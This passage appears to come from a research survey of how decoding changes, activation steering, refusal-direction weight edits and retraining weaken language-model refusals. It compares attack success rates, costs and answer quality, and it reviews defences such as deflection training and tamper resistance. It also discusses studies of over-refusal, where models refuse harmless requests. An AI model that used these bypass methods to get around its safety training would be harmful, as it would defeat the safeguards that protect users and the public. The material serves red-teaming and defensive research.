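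Researchers could test how much safety training depends on the first words of a reply by applying the contrast to the first few tokens only, to everything after them, or to the whole output, on a current reasoning model with strong safety training. They would need to test the reasoning and the final answer separately. If applying the contrast only at the start produced nearly as many harmful answers as applying it throughout, shallow safety training would still be a problem, and the answers would probably be fluent because ordinary decoding would write most of them. If the model usually returned to a refusal once the contrast ended, the contrast would have to continue through the whole reply, and the strength needed to prevent a refusal might be high enough to spoil the answer.

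## Can guidance meant to be helpful weaken refusals?

The company in the crime story asked for a character who answers everything, so it might have expected some loss of caution. Most developers who adjust a model while it runs want something more ordinary, such as tidier formatting or fewer refusals of harmless questions. But where refusals depend heavily on the first words of a reply, any adjustment that changes those words could weaken refusals of harmful requests, even if the developer never thought about safety.

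### Steering learned from harmless data

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state. They imagined a developer who steers a model to make it more useful, and an attacker who can only send the model messages and can't see or change the steering.

They made two vectors for each of three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. For the compliance vector, they paired 100 ordinary instructions with a short refusal and a short willing reply, then found the direction that separates the model's internal states in the two cases. For the JSON vector, they averaged the difference in internal states between 400 prompts with an instruction to answer in JSON, a machine-readable data format, and the same prompts without it. None of this data involved harmful requests. Both vectors had the effect a developer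 would want. The table gives the results as percentages, each from 100 prompts.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-7B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, no steering | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Replies in valid JSON, no steering | 61 | 63 | 69 |
| Replies in valid JSON, JSON vector | 74 | 69 | 81 |

Xiong and colleagues then tried 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, first sent directly and then through an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. Each cell in the table gives three attack success rates in percent, as judged by HarmBench's classifier: without steering, with the compliance vector and with the JSON vector.

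| Model | Direct requests | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0, 16, 11.5 | 77, 94.25, 88.75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2, 38.5, 20 | 71, 81.25, 79.5 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 3.25, 25.5, 15.5 | 71, 93.5, 90.25 |

On Llama 3, the compliance vector removed only two refusals per 100 harmless requests but produced harmful responses to 146 more of the 400 harmful ones. This isn't very surprising, because the vector points away from refusal, even though the examples used to find it were harmless. The JSON vector is a better test of whether guidance with an innocent goal can weaken refusals, and it still raised the success rate of direct requests by 11.5 to 18 percentage points.

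The paper describes steering as a "force multiplier" for attacks and puts the highest success rate at about 99%, but the highest figure in its results is 94.25%. Only one of the six increases, for the JSON vector on Gemma, was clearly larger under attack than for direct requests. Both of Llama 3's increases were much smaller under attack. The attack already succeeded more than 70% of the time, so there was less room for an increase. In Llama 2, the compliance vector still cut the attack's failures from 23% to about 6%.

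The measured size of the effect also depends on the classifier used to identify refusals. On another set of harmful requests, unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% according to one classifier and 86% according to a second. With the compliance vector, these rates fell to 11% and 30%. With the JSON vector, refusals fell by only three to five percentage points in each model, according to the second classifier.

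### Why harmful requests came to look harmless

Xiong and colleagues explain the loss of refusals by a change in how the model represents a request. In Llama 3, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the internal state at any layer. Such a classifier multiplies the internal state *h* by a list of weights *w* and compares the resulting score with a threshold. Adding a steering vector *v* at strength *s* changes the score to

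$$w \cdot (h + s\,v) = w \cdot h + s\,(w \cdot v)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the request. If it's negative, the classifier scores every request as slightly less harmful, and the harmful requests closest to the threshold are classified as harmless. If refusal depends on a similar score inside the model, the model answers those requests.

To illustrate this, Xiong and colleagues flattened Llama 3's internal states at a late layer into a two-dimensional map and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. Steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. They acknowledge that such maps are only a rough guide. The JSON vector moved nearly as many requests across the line as the compliance vector but led to only about half as many harmful responses, so crossing the line can't fully explain the harmful responses.

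They also found that the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens, which fits the evidence that safety training is shallow. But they didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same size. When Guardieiro and colleagues made that comparison for their own method, random vectors broke refusals 82.5% of the time. So the JSON vector might weaken refusals mainly because it disturbs the model rather than because it affects formatting.

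A developer may be able to avoid much of the damage. Xiong and colleagues made another compliance vector for Llama 3 from 50 harmless requests paired with compliant replies and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. With this vector, direct harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 4% without steering and 36% with the original vector. The model still refused slightly fewer harmless requests than it did without steering. Under the automated attack, the success rate was 76% with the new vector, 73% without steering and 93% with the original vector. The main results give 81% for the original vector under the same attack, so the figures under attack may vary a good deal between runs or samples.

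### Newer and larger models

The compliance vector had a smaller direct effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons about safety before it answers. Harmful responses to direct requests rose from 0% to 6% (three of 50 requests), while the automated attack's success rate rose from 62% to 84%. The pattern was similar in a version of Llama 3 with extra training against jailbreaks, where the rate rose from 0% to 2% without the attack and from 52% to 70% with it. Testing only direct requests would have made the steering look nearly harmless in both models.

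Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, deliberately steered a model towards harmful compliance, but produced less of it than Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector did unintentionally in Llama 3 and Gemma. They made a vector from 50 pairs of prompts that contrast complying with harmful requests and refusing them, and added it to Qwen 2.5 32B at four strengths, each double the last. The model complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench without steering, and with 2%, 4%, 13% and 19% as the strength increased. At the highest strength, 55% of its replies to a separate set of factual questions were incoherent, so stronger steering would probably have increased both incoherence and harmful compliance.

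This suggests that a larger model can withstand a lot of steering, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Fonseca Rivera and Africa changed one layer at the last token of the prompt, whereas Xiong and colleagues applied the compliance vector in several layers while the model wrote its reply. Guidance also acts throughout the reply, so it is closer to Xiong and colleagues' set-up in that respect. The two teams also used different harmful requests, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa counted compliance by matching phrases.

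Fonseca Rivera and Africa mainly wanted to know whether models can learn to notice steering. They trained Qwen to report when a vector had been added and which concept it represented, using everyday concepts and ordinary instructions. Before any steering, the trained model complied with 23% of the harmful requests, so the harmless training had weakened its refusals at least as much as the strongest deliberate steering had weakened the original model's. At the highest steering strength, the trained model complied with 55%.

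### From internal states to output probabilities

These experiments are evidence about guidance only by analogy. Steering acts on the model's internal state and can change how the model represents a request. Because guidance acts only on the logits, it can't make the model represent a harmful request as harmless before the first word is generated. After that, the model's input includes words generated under guidance, which may affect how it represents the conversation.

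The other half of the explanation, about the first few tokens, applies more directly to guidance. Suppose a company contrasts a system prompt that asks for JSON with a default one, and a user sends a harmful request. With the default prompt, the reply opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and with a curly bracket, which usually starts a JSON reply, 1% of the time. With the JSON prompt, these probabilities are 70% and 25%. Guidance at α = 1 raises the probability of the bracket to about 92% and lowers that of "Sorry" to 8%, although nothing in either prompt favours answering the request.

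A model that has started its answer in JSON could still refuse in that format, and one with deeper safety training probably would. But refusals rarely start that way, and many models have had little training in refusing from such an opening. Dong and colleagues used guidance to strengthen formatting rules and found modest gains, but didn't check whether the same setting changed how the models responded to harmful requests.

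### Subtracting refusal from every reply

Self-CD is a closer case because it changes output probabilities to make a model more helpful. It moves the output away from what a safety prompt encourages. Shi and colleagues designed it after tracing how much each word affected two 2023 chat models when they classified questions as safe or unsafe. The word "kill" had about as much influence in a question about a Python process as in one about a person, and a safety prompt increased that influence. The prompt also made stock refusals much more predictable. For Llama-2-7B, it lowered their perplexity, which falls as a model assigns a text higher probability, from 83.0 to 21.9.

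Shi and colleagues therefore treated the safety prompt's effect as an overreaction to subtract. On OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions containing alarming words, eight models refused an average of 29.6% of the questions with the safety prompt, 14.7% without it and 6.7% with Self-CD.

A safety prompt also makes a model more likely to refuse requests it should refuse, and Self-CD subtracts that effect too. Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 3 points on a harmful request without the safety prompt and by 7 points with it. At α = 1, the lead becomes 3 − (7 − 3) = −1, and the model starts to answer. If the prompt had raised the lead only from 3 to 4, the model would still refuse. For a given starting lead, the more a safety prompt strengthens the refusal of a harmful request, the more Self-CD weakens it.

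Shi and colleagues could easily have missed this in their safety check, because they recorded which of two responses was safer and didn't count how many harmful requests the model started answering.

In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi and colleagues later counted refusals under ordinary decoding, Self-CD, and their own adaptive method, AdaCD. Each cell gives the three refusal percentages in that order, averaged over three datasets.

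| Model | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests | Malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6, 19.9, 16.6 | 99.3, 91.5, 99.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 41.2, 36.5, 33.0 | 99.7, 94.5, 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8, 8.7, 7.9 | 99.4, 93.4, 99.7 |

Some of the refusals that Self-CD removed may have become gibberish. Qi and colleagues found that AdaCD often produced broken text when they removed its plausibility cutoff, and they say Self-CD has the same weakness. One model without the cutoff replied "Airort delays K" when asked for good ways to kill time at the airport. The classifier's labels also became unreliable. For Llama 3, it reported fewer refusals of malicious requests without the cutoff, but more refusals of harmless ones.

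*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted only responses that gave substantive help, so gibberish can't explain its results. It found that models refuse more harmless requests when the user first expresses distress, and sometimes offer comfort without answering the question. It tested several remedies on emotionally worded requests, including both decoding methods. The cells again show ordinary decoding, Self-CD and AdaCD.

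| Model | Harmless requests left unanswered (%) | Harmful requests given substantive help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4, 4.7, 8.3 | 0.0, 31.8, 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9, 2.6, 10.9 | 0.5, 18.2, 1.0 |

The Self-CD results are the strongest evidence that a decoding method meant to be helpful can seriously weaken refusals. Self-CD lowered Llama's safety by about two points for every point it gained on harmless requests. The rates are uncertain because each is an average over three sets of a few dozen requests, and results varied between sets. Qwen3-8B helped with 30% of the HarmBench requests but only 3% of the XSTest requests, and the latter is close to what Qi and colleagues found for XSTest. Llama helped with 41% of the XSTest requests. The comparison also covers only emotionally worded requests, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

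Reducing refusals doesn't have to weaken safety this much. Miao and colleagues' own method uses activation steering to reverse only the part of the refusal signal that the emotional wording had added. Both models still left 7.3% of harmless requests unanswered, while the share of harmful requests they helped with stayed at 0% for Llama and rose to 2.1% for Qwen.

### Deciding when to subtract

Self-CD can only push away from refusal, which is its main weakness. AdaCD instead uses two checks at each token to decide whether to add or subtract the effect of its refusal prompt. The first check takes the most likely token with the refusal prompt and finds its rank without the prompt. One divided by that rank must be at least 0.9, so the token must rank first without the prompt too. The second check requires the model's top probability without the prompt to be at least 90% of its top probability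 with it. AdaCD adds the prompt's effect if both checks pass and subtracts it otherwise.

The method applies this rule to the first ten tokens and leaves the rest to ordinary decoding. Applying it to the whole reply changed the average refusal rates by at most about one point, as we would expect if the opening largely determines whether these models refuse. Because the rule covers only ten tokens, AdaCD takes only 2% to 5% longer per token than ordinary decoding, whereas Self-CD takes about twice as long.

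AdaCD relies on the model to recognize harmful requests, so it may fail where the model does. Qi and colleagues tested it on malicious requests sent directly, nearly all of which the models already refused. Successful jailbreaks, such as those Xu and colleagues examined for SafeDecoding, make some other opening more likely than a refusal. AdaCD's first check would then fail, and the method would lower the probability of refusal, whereas SafeDecoding would raise it. AdaCD could therefore look safe on direct requests and still make jailbreaks more effective, much as the compliance vector did with GPT-OSS-20B.

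### Treating the first token differently

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, subtract refusal only at the first token. Their method, SRC, begins inside the network. It identifies attention heads (the components that pass information between words) that react too strongly to harmless nouns in alarming sentences, such as "process" in a question about killing one. When a reply seems about to open with a refusal, SRC turns those heads down. It then combines the adjusted model's logits, *z*, with the original model's logits under a strict safety prompt, $z_{\text{safe}}$. For a number *b* between 0 and 1, the rule is

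$$\text{first token: } z - b\,z_{\text{safe}} \qquad\qquad \text{later tokens: } (1-b)\,z + b\,z_{\text{safe}}$$

The first expression uses the same arithmetic as ROSE, except that it steers away from a safe prompt instead of a harmful one. The second is a weighted average, so each later logit falls between the adjusted model's and the safety-prompted model's. The first is meant to prevent an unnecessary refusal at the start, and the second to restore some caution in case the request really is harmful.

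Whether the model still refuses at the first token depends on how far "Sorry" leads "Sure" in the adjusted model and how far it leads with the safety prompt. With *b* at 0.8, if those leads are 2 and 3 points, the result is 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, and the model answers. If they are 8 and 9 points, the result is 8 − 0.8 × 9 = 0.8, and the model refuses. A strong refusal is therefore more likely to remain than a weak one, even though the safety prompt added one point in both cases.

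Wang and colleagues tested SRC on models they had safety-trained themselves. The cells below show results for the starting model, Self-CD and SRC. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench, one of five over-refusal tests they used.

| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | Harmful requests handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72, 77, 87 | 72, 76, 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34, 80, 87 | 95, 94, 92 |
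| Llama-3-8B | 59, 61, 86 | 93, 82, 90 |

SRC made both larger models much more willing to answer harmless requests but lowered each one's safety score by three points. Self-CD did worst on Llama 3, where it lowered the safety score by eleven points and hardly reduced over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the safety score by only one point, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 71% to 57%.

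Wang and colleagues ran SRC on Llama 3 with and without the two-part rule. With the rule, the model answered 96% of the harmless questions in OKTest, up from 70%, and 99% of those in XSTest, up from 93%. On XSTest's harmful half, safe responses fell from 87% to 84%. They removed both parts of the rule together, so the comparison doesn't show whether the later correction recovered any safety lost at the first token. They acknowledge that too strong an intervention can still weaken refusals of harmful requests.

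## What decoding methods add for someone who already holds the weights

Developers who use Self-CD or SRC want a model to refuse fewer harmless requests. Someone who has a model's weights and wants it to stop refusing altogether can retrain it on examples of compliance or edit the weights directly. If either method works well with little effort, a decoding attack adds little to what that person could already do.

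### Cost and access

The table compares three decoding methods with editing and retraining. The last column gives the extra computation per token, relative to running one model normally.

| Method | Retraining | What runs for each token | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance between two prompts | None | The model, twice | About 100% |
| Emulated disalignment | None | A base model and its safety-trained version | About 100% |
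| Weak-to-strong | One small model, for the best results | The large model and two small ones | About 20% |
| Editing the weights | None | The edited model | None |
| Retraining | The model itself | The retrained model | None |

The 20% is Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model with two helpers, each a tenth of its size. Helpers with 1.3 billion parameters would add 3.7%, but the attack succeeded less often with them.

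The decoding methods also need token probabilities, preferably for the whole vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the five most likely tokens, which were available for some closed models at the time, would be enough to reverse safety training. Zhao and colleagues think their method could work on closed models if some probabilities are available, but they didn't test this. For now, most people who can use these methods could also edit or retrain the model.

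Contrasting two models usually also requires a shared vocabulary, but the byte-level conversion by Hayase and colleagues removes this requirement for most current open-weight models. On average, it adds less than one token's worth of computation per byte. Anyone using it still needs access to each model's probabilities.

### Cheaper ways to remove refusals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* describes a small edit to the weights that stops a model from representing refusal in its internal state. The researchers tested 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. The edit requires no retraining or examples of harmful answers.

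The edit also leaves most abilities intact. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on grade-school maths. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell in every model, by 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B. The researchers suspect this is because the test's questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes come close to topics that models refuse.

On HarmBench, the edit made three Qwen models give harmful answers to 78% to 84% of requests. Three Llama 2 models did so for only 4% to 23% of requests with their default system prompt, but for 61% to 80% without it, and anyone running the model themselves can leave the system prompt out. The researchers conclude that their method makes it slightly easier to remove refusals but doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove them by retraining. The same argument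 can be made about decoding attacks.

Some developers have tried to make refusals survive retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such safeguards on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Simple attacks that involved no retraining raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, while scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 1.5 points. Kuo and colleagues argue that the models still have harmful knowledge from their original training, and that the safeguards only suppress it.

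Their main figures come from trying up to 96 variants of an attack on each request and counting a success if any worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the success rate against one safeguard on HarmBench was 8% instead of 93%. But five variants were enough to reach 90%, so needing several attempts wouldn't protect the model for long.

None of this shows that decoding is less effective than the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues compared the weak-to-strong method with retraining on three 13-billion-parameter models. On AdvBench, Llama-2-13B answered 93.7% of requests after retraining and 99.4% with the weak-to-strong method, and a reward model scored the answers about equally harmful (3.73 and 3.85). Results for the other two models were similar, with decoding matching or slightly exceeding retraining on most measures. However, retraining a model of that size takes little compute,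 and the main argument for the method is that it could work on models that take far more compute to retrain.

Comparing success rates across papers doesn't help either. On Llama-2-70B, the weak-to-strong method reached 99% and the weight edit 63% without the system prompt. The first figure is the share of AdvBench requests that the model didn't refuse, while the second is the share of HarmBench requests for which a trained classifier judged the answer harmful, so the gap could come entirely from how success was measured.

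### What decoding might still offer

Decoding needs no training data, which makes it simpler than retraining but not much simpler than the weight edit. The weak-to-strong method also lost most of its success when an ordinary base model replaced the retrained small model, with its success rate falling to 35% to 40%.

That lower figure may understate the effect. On Llama-2-70B, the phrase check counted 36% of the responses to AdvBench as answers, yet GPT-4's average harm rating was 3.36 out of 5. If the other 64% had been refusals rated 1, the average would have been at most about 2.4, even if every answer had been rated 5. Either the average leaves out refusals, or the phrase check misclassified many harmful answers as refusals, in which case the version without retraining is more dangerous than its success rate suggests.

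A user can also switch a decoding method on for one request and off for the next, because it doesn't change the weights. This is convenient, but Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can get the same result by sending harmless requests to the original model and harmful ones to an altered copy. The weight edit also has an equivalent that acts only while the model runs, so a user could switch that on and off too.

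Model size is probably the best reason to expect decoding to matter. Retraining a model usually takes much more memory than running it, and the weak-to-strong method confines the retraining to a small model. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), 40 times as many as the largest Llama 2 model, so far fewer people could afford to retrain it.

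Still, the largest target in the decoding experiments described so far was gpt-oss-120b, less than a twentieth of that size, and the original weak-to-strong method mostly failed on it. The weight edit might also remain cheap. If its cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, editing a model the size of Kimi K3 would take less than $200 of computing for someone with hardware that could hold the model. But the researchers who developed the edit caution that their findings may not hold for larger models, so it may not work as well at that size.

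The argument about easier alternatives also assumes that someone wants to remove the refusals. The company in the crime story has no reason to retrain its model to help poisoners, but it might well amplify the system prompt to keep a character consistent. It needs to know whether that amplification weakens refusals, even if editing the weights would be an easier way to remove them.

### Are the answers any use?

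A response that isn't a refusal can still be wrong, and a person who needs a model's help with something dangerous may be unable to tell. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attack gets past its refusals:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the answers obtained by the attack}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

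The original accuracy is the same model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse. The formula excludes responses that are still refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from the attack's success rate.

Measuring how much accuracy a model loses under attack requires questions with known answers, which most harmful requests lack. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, with a system prompt or through training, and tried eight attacks to make them answer. The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Some of the attacks that heavily rewrote the request caused the largest losses, while retraining the model to answer again largely preserved its accuracy. An attack's success rate poorly predicted the loss it caused.

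They also tested the safety training that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had, by rewording maths problems to mention things like bombs. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one case, a model worked through a problem in detail but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A judge looking only for a detailed, compliant response would have counted it as a success.

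More capable models may lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 prompt-based attacks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice science question sets, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not rely on attacks making a model much less capable when they argue that it is safe.

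Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Of the 28 attacks Zhu and colleagues used, 19 hid the request in a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each attack, which would reduce the measured loss.

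Even strong models lost more performance on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Someone who wants a model to carry out a complicated plan may therefore get less from an attack than someone who wants a fact.

Neither paper tested decoding attacks, which should affect accuracy differently. A decoding attack leaves the request in plain words, so the model doesn't have to decipher it. But the attack interferes with the choice of tokens throughout the reply, and applying it too strongly ruins the text, as happened in the over-optimized outputs of emulated disalignment.

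In Lu and colleagues' experiment with a model trained to refuse maths problems, the weak-to-strong method reduced accuracy by roughly 2% to 12% under Nikolić and colleagues' formula, assuming the model attempted nearly all of the competition problems under the attack. Guidance between two prompts can reduce accuracy more. Self-CD lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a broad knowledge test by about a fifth, although the questions were harmless. The weight edit lowered scores on similar tests by almost nothing, so on the existing evidence, a wrongdoer who holds the weights has little reason to choose decoding for the quality of its answers.

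### More capable models to download

The harm from a failed refusal depends on what the model can do, and many decoding experiments used Llama 2 or models of similar ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared current open-weight models with the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

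Open-weight models have also been about three months behind closed models in the past. By the same measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its 2024 release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The stakes have grown because closed models have become far more capable and open-weight models have kept up.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, reports an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Open-weight models may therefore be less capable than their public scores suggest. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

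Even a model several months behind can be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Llama 2 could not have done anything comparable, even without its refusals. According to Maier, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. If a developer really has removed an ability, getting past a refusal gains an attacker much less.

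### A comparison that would settle the dispute

Researchers would need to apply two-prompt guidance, a contrast with smaller models, the weight edit and retraining to the same models, including a current one that is expensive to retrain. They would compare each result with the unmodified model. Each method should get the same budget, covering hardware, preparation, the search for good settings and generating the answers. The budget should include generation because decoding methods add computation to every reply, while a weight edit is made only once.

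To measure harm, evaluators could send all versions the same harmful requests, allow each method the same number of attempts, and use a judge to check whether the answers are specific and usable. To measure quality, they could follow Nikolić and colleagues and use questions that have known answers but that the model has learned to refuse. Some of these should take many steps to solve, because Zhu and colleagues saw the largest losses on such questions. Nikolić and colleagues also suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, which would show what the models could do before they learned to refuse.

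If the weight edit gave answers as harmful and accurate as decoding does, for less money at every model size, decoding would add little for people who hold the weights. The remaining concerns would be accidental loss of refusals and providers that reveal token probabilities or offer guidance as a setting. If decoding worked on models that people couldn't afford to retrain and that the edit didn't affect, developers would have to treat it as a separate risk when deciding whether to release a model's weights.

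## Which safeguards work against changes to decoding

The developer of an open-weight model can protect it only through training, because users can remove any other safeguard. A provider that hosts the model also controls the decoder, the system prompt and the text that reaches the customer, so it can add safeguards that work even when the model fails to refuse.

### Making harmful answers less likely

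Zhao and colleagues tried a simple defence against their own weak-to-strong attack. They trained Llama-2-13B-Chat for 100 steps to make 200 harmful answers less likely. This hardly affected the model's score on grade-school maths (35.0% before and after, when the prompt included three worked examples).

The paper's introduction reports a 20% drop in attack success. In the detailed results, success rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points for attacks that search for a favourable sampling setting, but by only 5 to 10 for the weak-to-strong attack. That attack had succeeded on about 99% of requests, so it would still succeed on roughly nine in ten.

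The formula suggests that the defence did so little because training the large model strengthens its refusals but doesn't change the two small models that the attack contrasts, so an attacker can compensate with a higher α. A high enough α damages the text, so a much stronger version of this defence might force the attacker to raise α until the answers are useless.

### Answering a harmless question instead

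Qi and colleagues trained models to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, but someone who controls the decoder can suppress that later refusal too. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues therefore trained models to give a safe answer that looks like compliance (*Strategic Deflection*, 2025).

GPT-4o turned each of 100 harmful requests into a harmless question on the same topic. For example, a request for ways to steal from a museum became a question about how museums protect their valuables. Each training case paired an answer to the harmless question with an answer to the harmful one, and both began with the same phrase agreeing to help, such as "Sure, here is a breakdown". Preference training then taught the model to favour the harmless answer. Because the openings were identical, the model had to learn to turn away from harm after apparently agreeing to help.

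The test attack forced replies to open with a phrase agreeing to the request and lowered the logits of words common in refusals. The table gives attack success rates in percent on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell gives the rate for the original model, then the rate for the model trained to deflect.

| Model | Direct request | Decoding attack |
|---|---|---|
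| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0, 1.5 | 92.6, 34.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.2, 0.0 | 89.3, 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.2, 0.4 | 94.7, 13.1 |

Deflection worked considerably better than Qi and colleagues' method, which left the attack's success rate on Llama 2 at 59.4%. The models trained to deflect still refused 86% to 98% of direct requests, which suggests that they deflect mainly when something prevents a refusal. Their scores on general tests changed little.

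The result depends heavily on the training method. When Rachidy and colleagues used the same data with direct preference optimization, a closely related method, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time on Llama 3.2. The usual training measurements looked good with both methods, so a developer would have to attack the finished model to find out whether the defence had worked.

The paper doesn't test guidance or a contrast between models, and deflection may not hold up as well against them. The test attack targeted a list of refusal words, few of which appear in a deflecting answer, but a contrast between models doesn't need such a list. In the museum example, the harmful answer starts with scouting the building and the harmless one with physical security. A small model retrained to comply would favour the harmful version, and the weak-to-strong method would add that preference to the large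 model's logits, counteracting its tendency to deflect.

Deflection could also mislead honest users. A novelist whose harmless request sounds suspicious may mistake a deflection for the model's best attempt, whereas a refusal would make it clear that the model hasn't answered. Rachidy and colleagues didn't measure how often their models deflect such requests.

### Resisting changes to the weights

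A model that resisted every decoding attack would still be vulnerable to retraining and to edits of its weights. Kuo and colleagues showed that simple attacks defeat two safeguards against retraining. They also proposed a defence against the edit that removes a model's internal representation of refusal. At each training step, their method applies this edit to a copy of the model, at the layer where it makes harmful answers most likely. The method then updates the original model to make harmful answers less likely in the edited copy, while also training the original on safe responses.

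On Gemma 3 1B, this cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. It also cut the success rate of forcing a reply to begin with a willing phrase, the tested attack closest to a change in decoding, from 20% to 5%. However, the model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but retraining on harmful data worked as well as before, about 77% of the time. Adding an older safeguard against retraining lowered retraining's success rate to 43%, while the edit's was 67%. Kuo and colleagues did not test contrasts between prompts or models. They conclude that a model will remain exploitable if training suppresses its harmful knowledge without removing it.

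Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested tampering more broadly in *TamperBench*, using nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Eight attacks retrain the model on harmful or harmless data, and the ninth alters its internal representation of the text while it runs. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the score on a broad knowledge test by more than a tenth. They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

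Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Without the limit on lost knowledge, the search sometimes selected models too damaged to be of much use. For example, the most harmful version of one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The best of them lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12 but scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models and found none that both resisted all the attacks and kept the model useful.

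Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. After a search for good settings, one reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker could take at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. Against full-strength retraining, the two defences tested this way still allowed harm scores of at least 0.82 on every model.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) is also about the difference between weak and strong attackers. A developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and found that each protects against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run. They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training for three passes over the same harmful data at three learning rates.

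In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. The exceptions were one defence that kept harm low throughout on Zephyr-7B, and several runs in which the model lost general ability as it became more harmful.

Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Zloczower and colleagues tested attacks on the logits, so we don't know how well these defences would resist guidance. But an attacker using guidance has the same advantage, because the developer must finish training before the attacker chooses the contrast pair and the strength.

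### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most direct way to keep a model from having harmful knowledge. In principle, this should work against guidance better than any refusal does, because guidance changes the probability of each token but can't supply facts the model never learned. If the model never learned a working recipe, raising α might keep the poisoner in the crime story in character, but his recipe would be wrong.

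A user could still supply the missing knowledge. They can paste a document into the prompt, and context-aware decoding would make the model rely on it more. Contrasting the model's predictions with a second model's can add knowledge from the second model, although the user could then ask that model directly.

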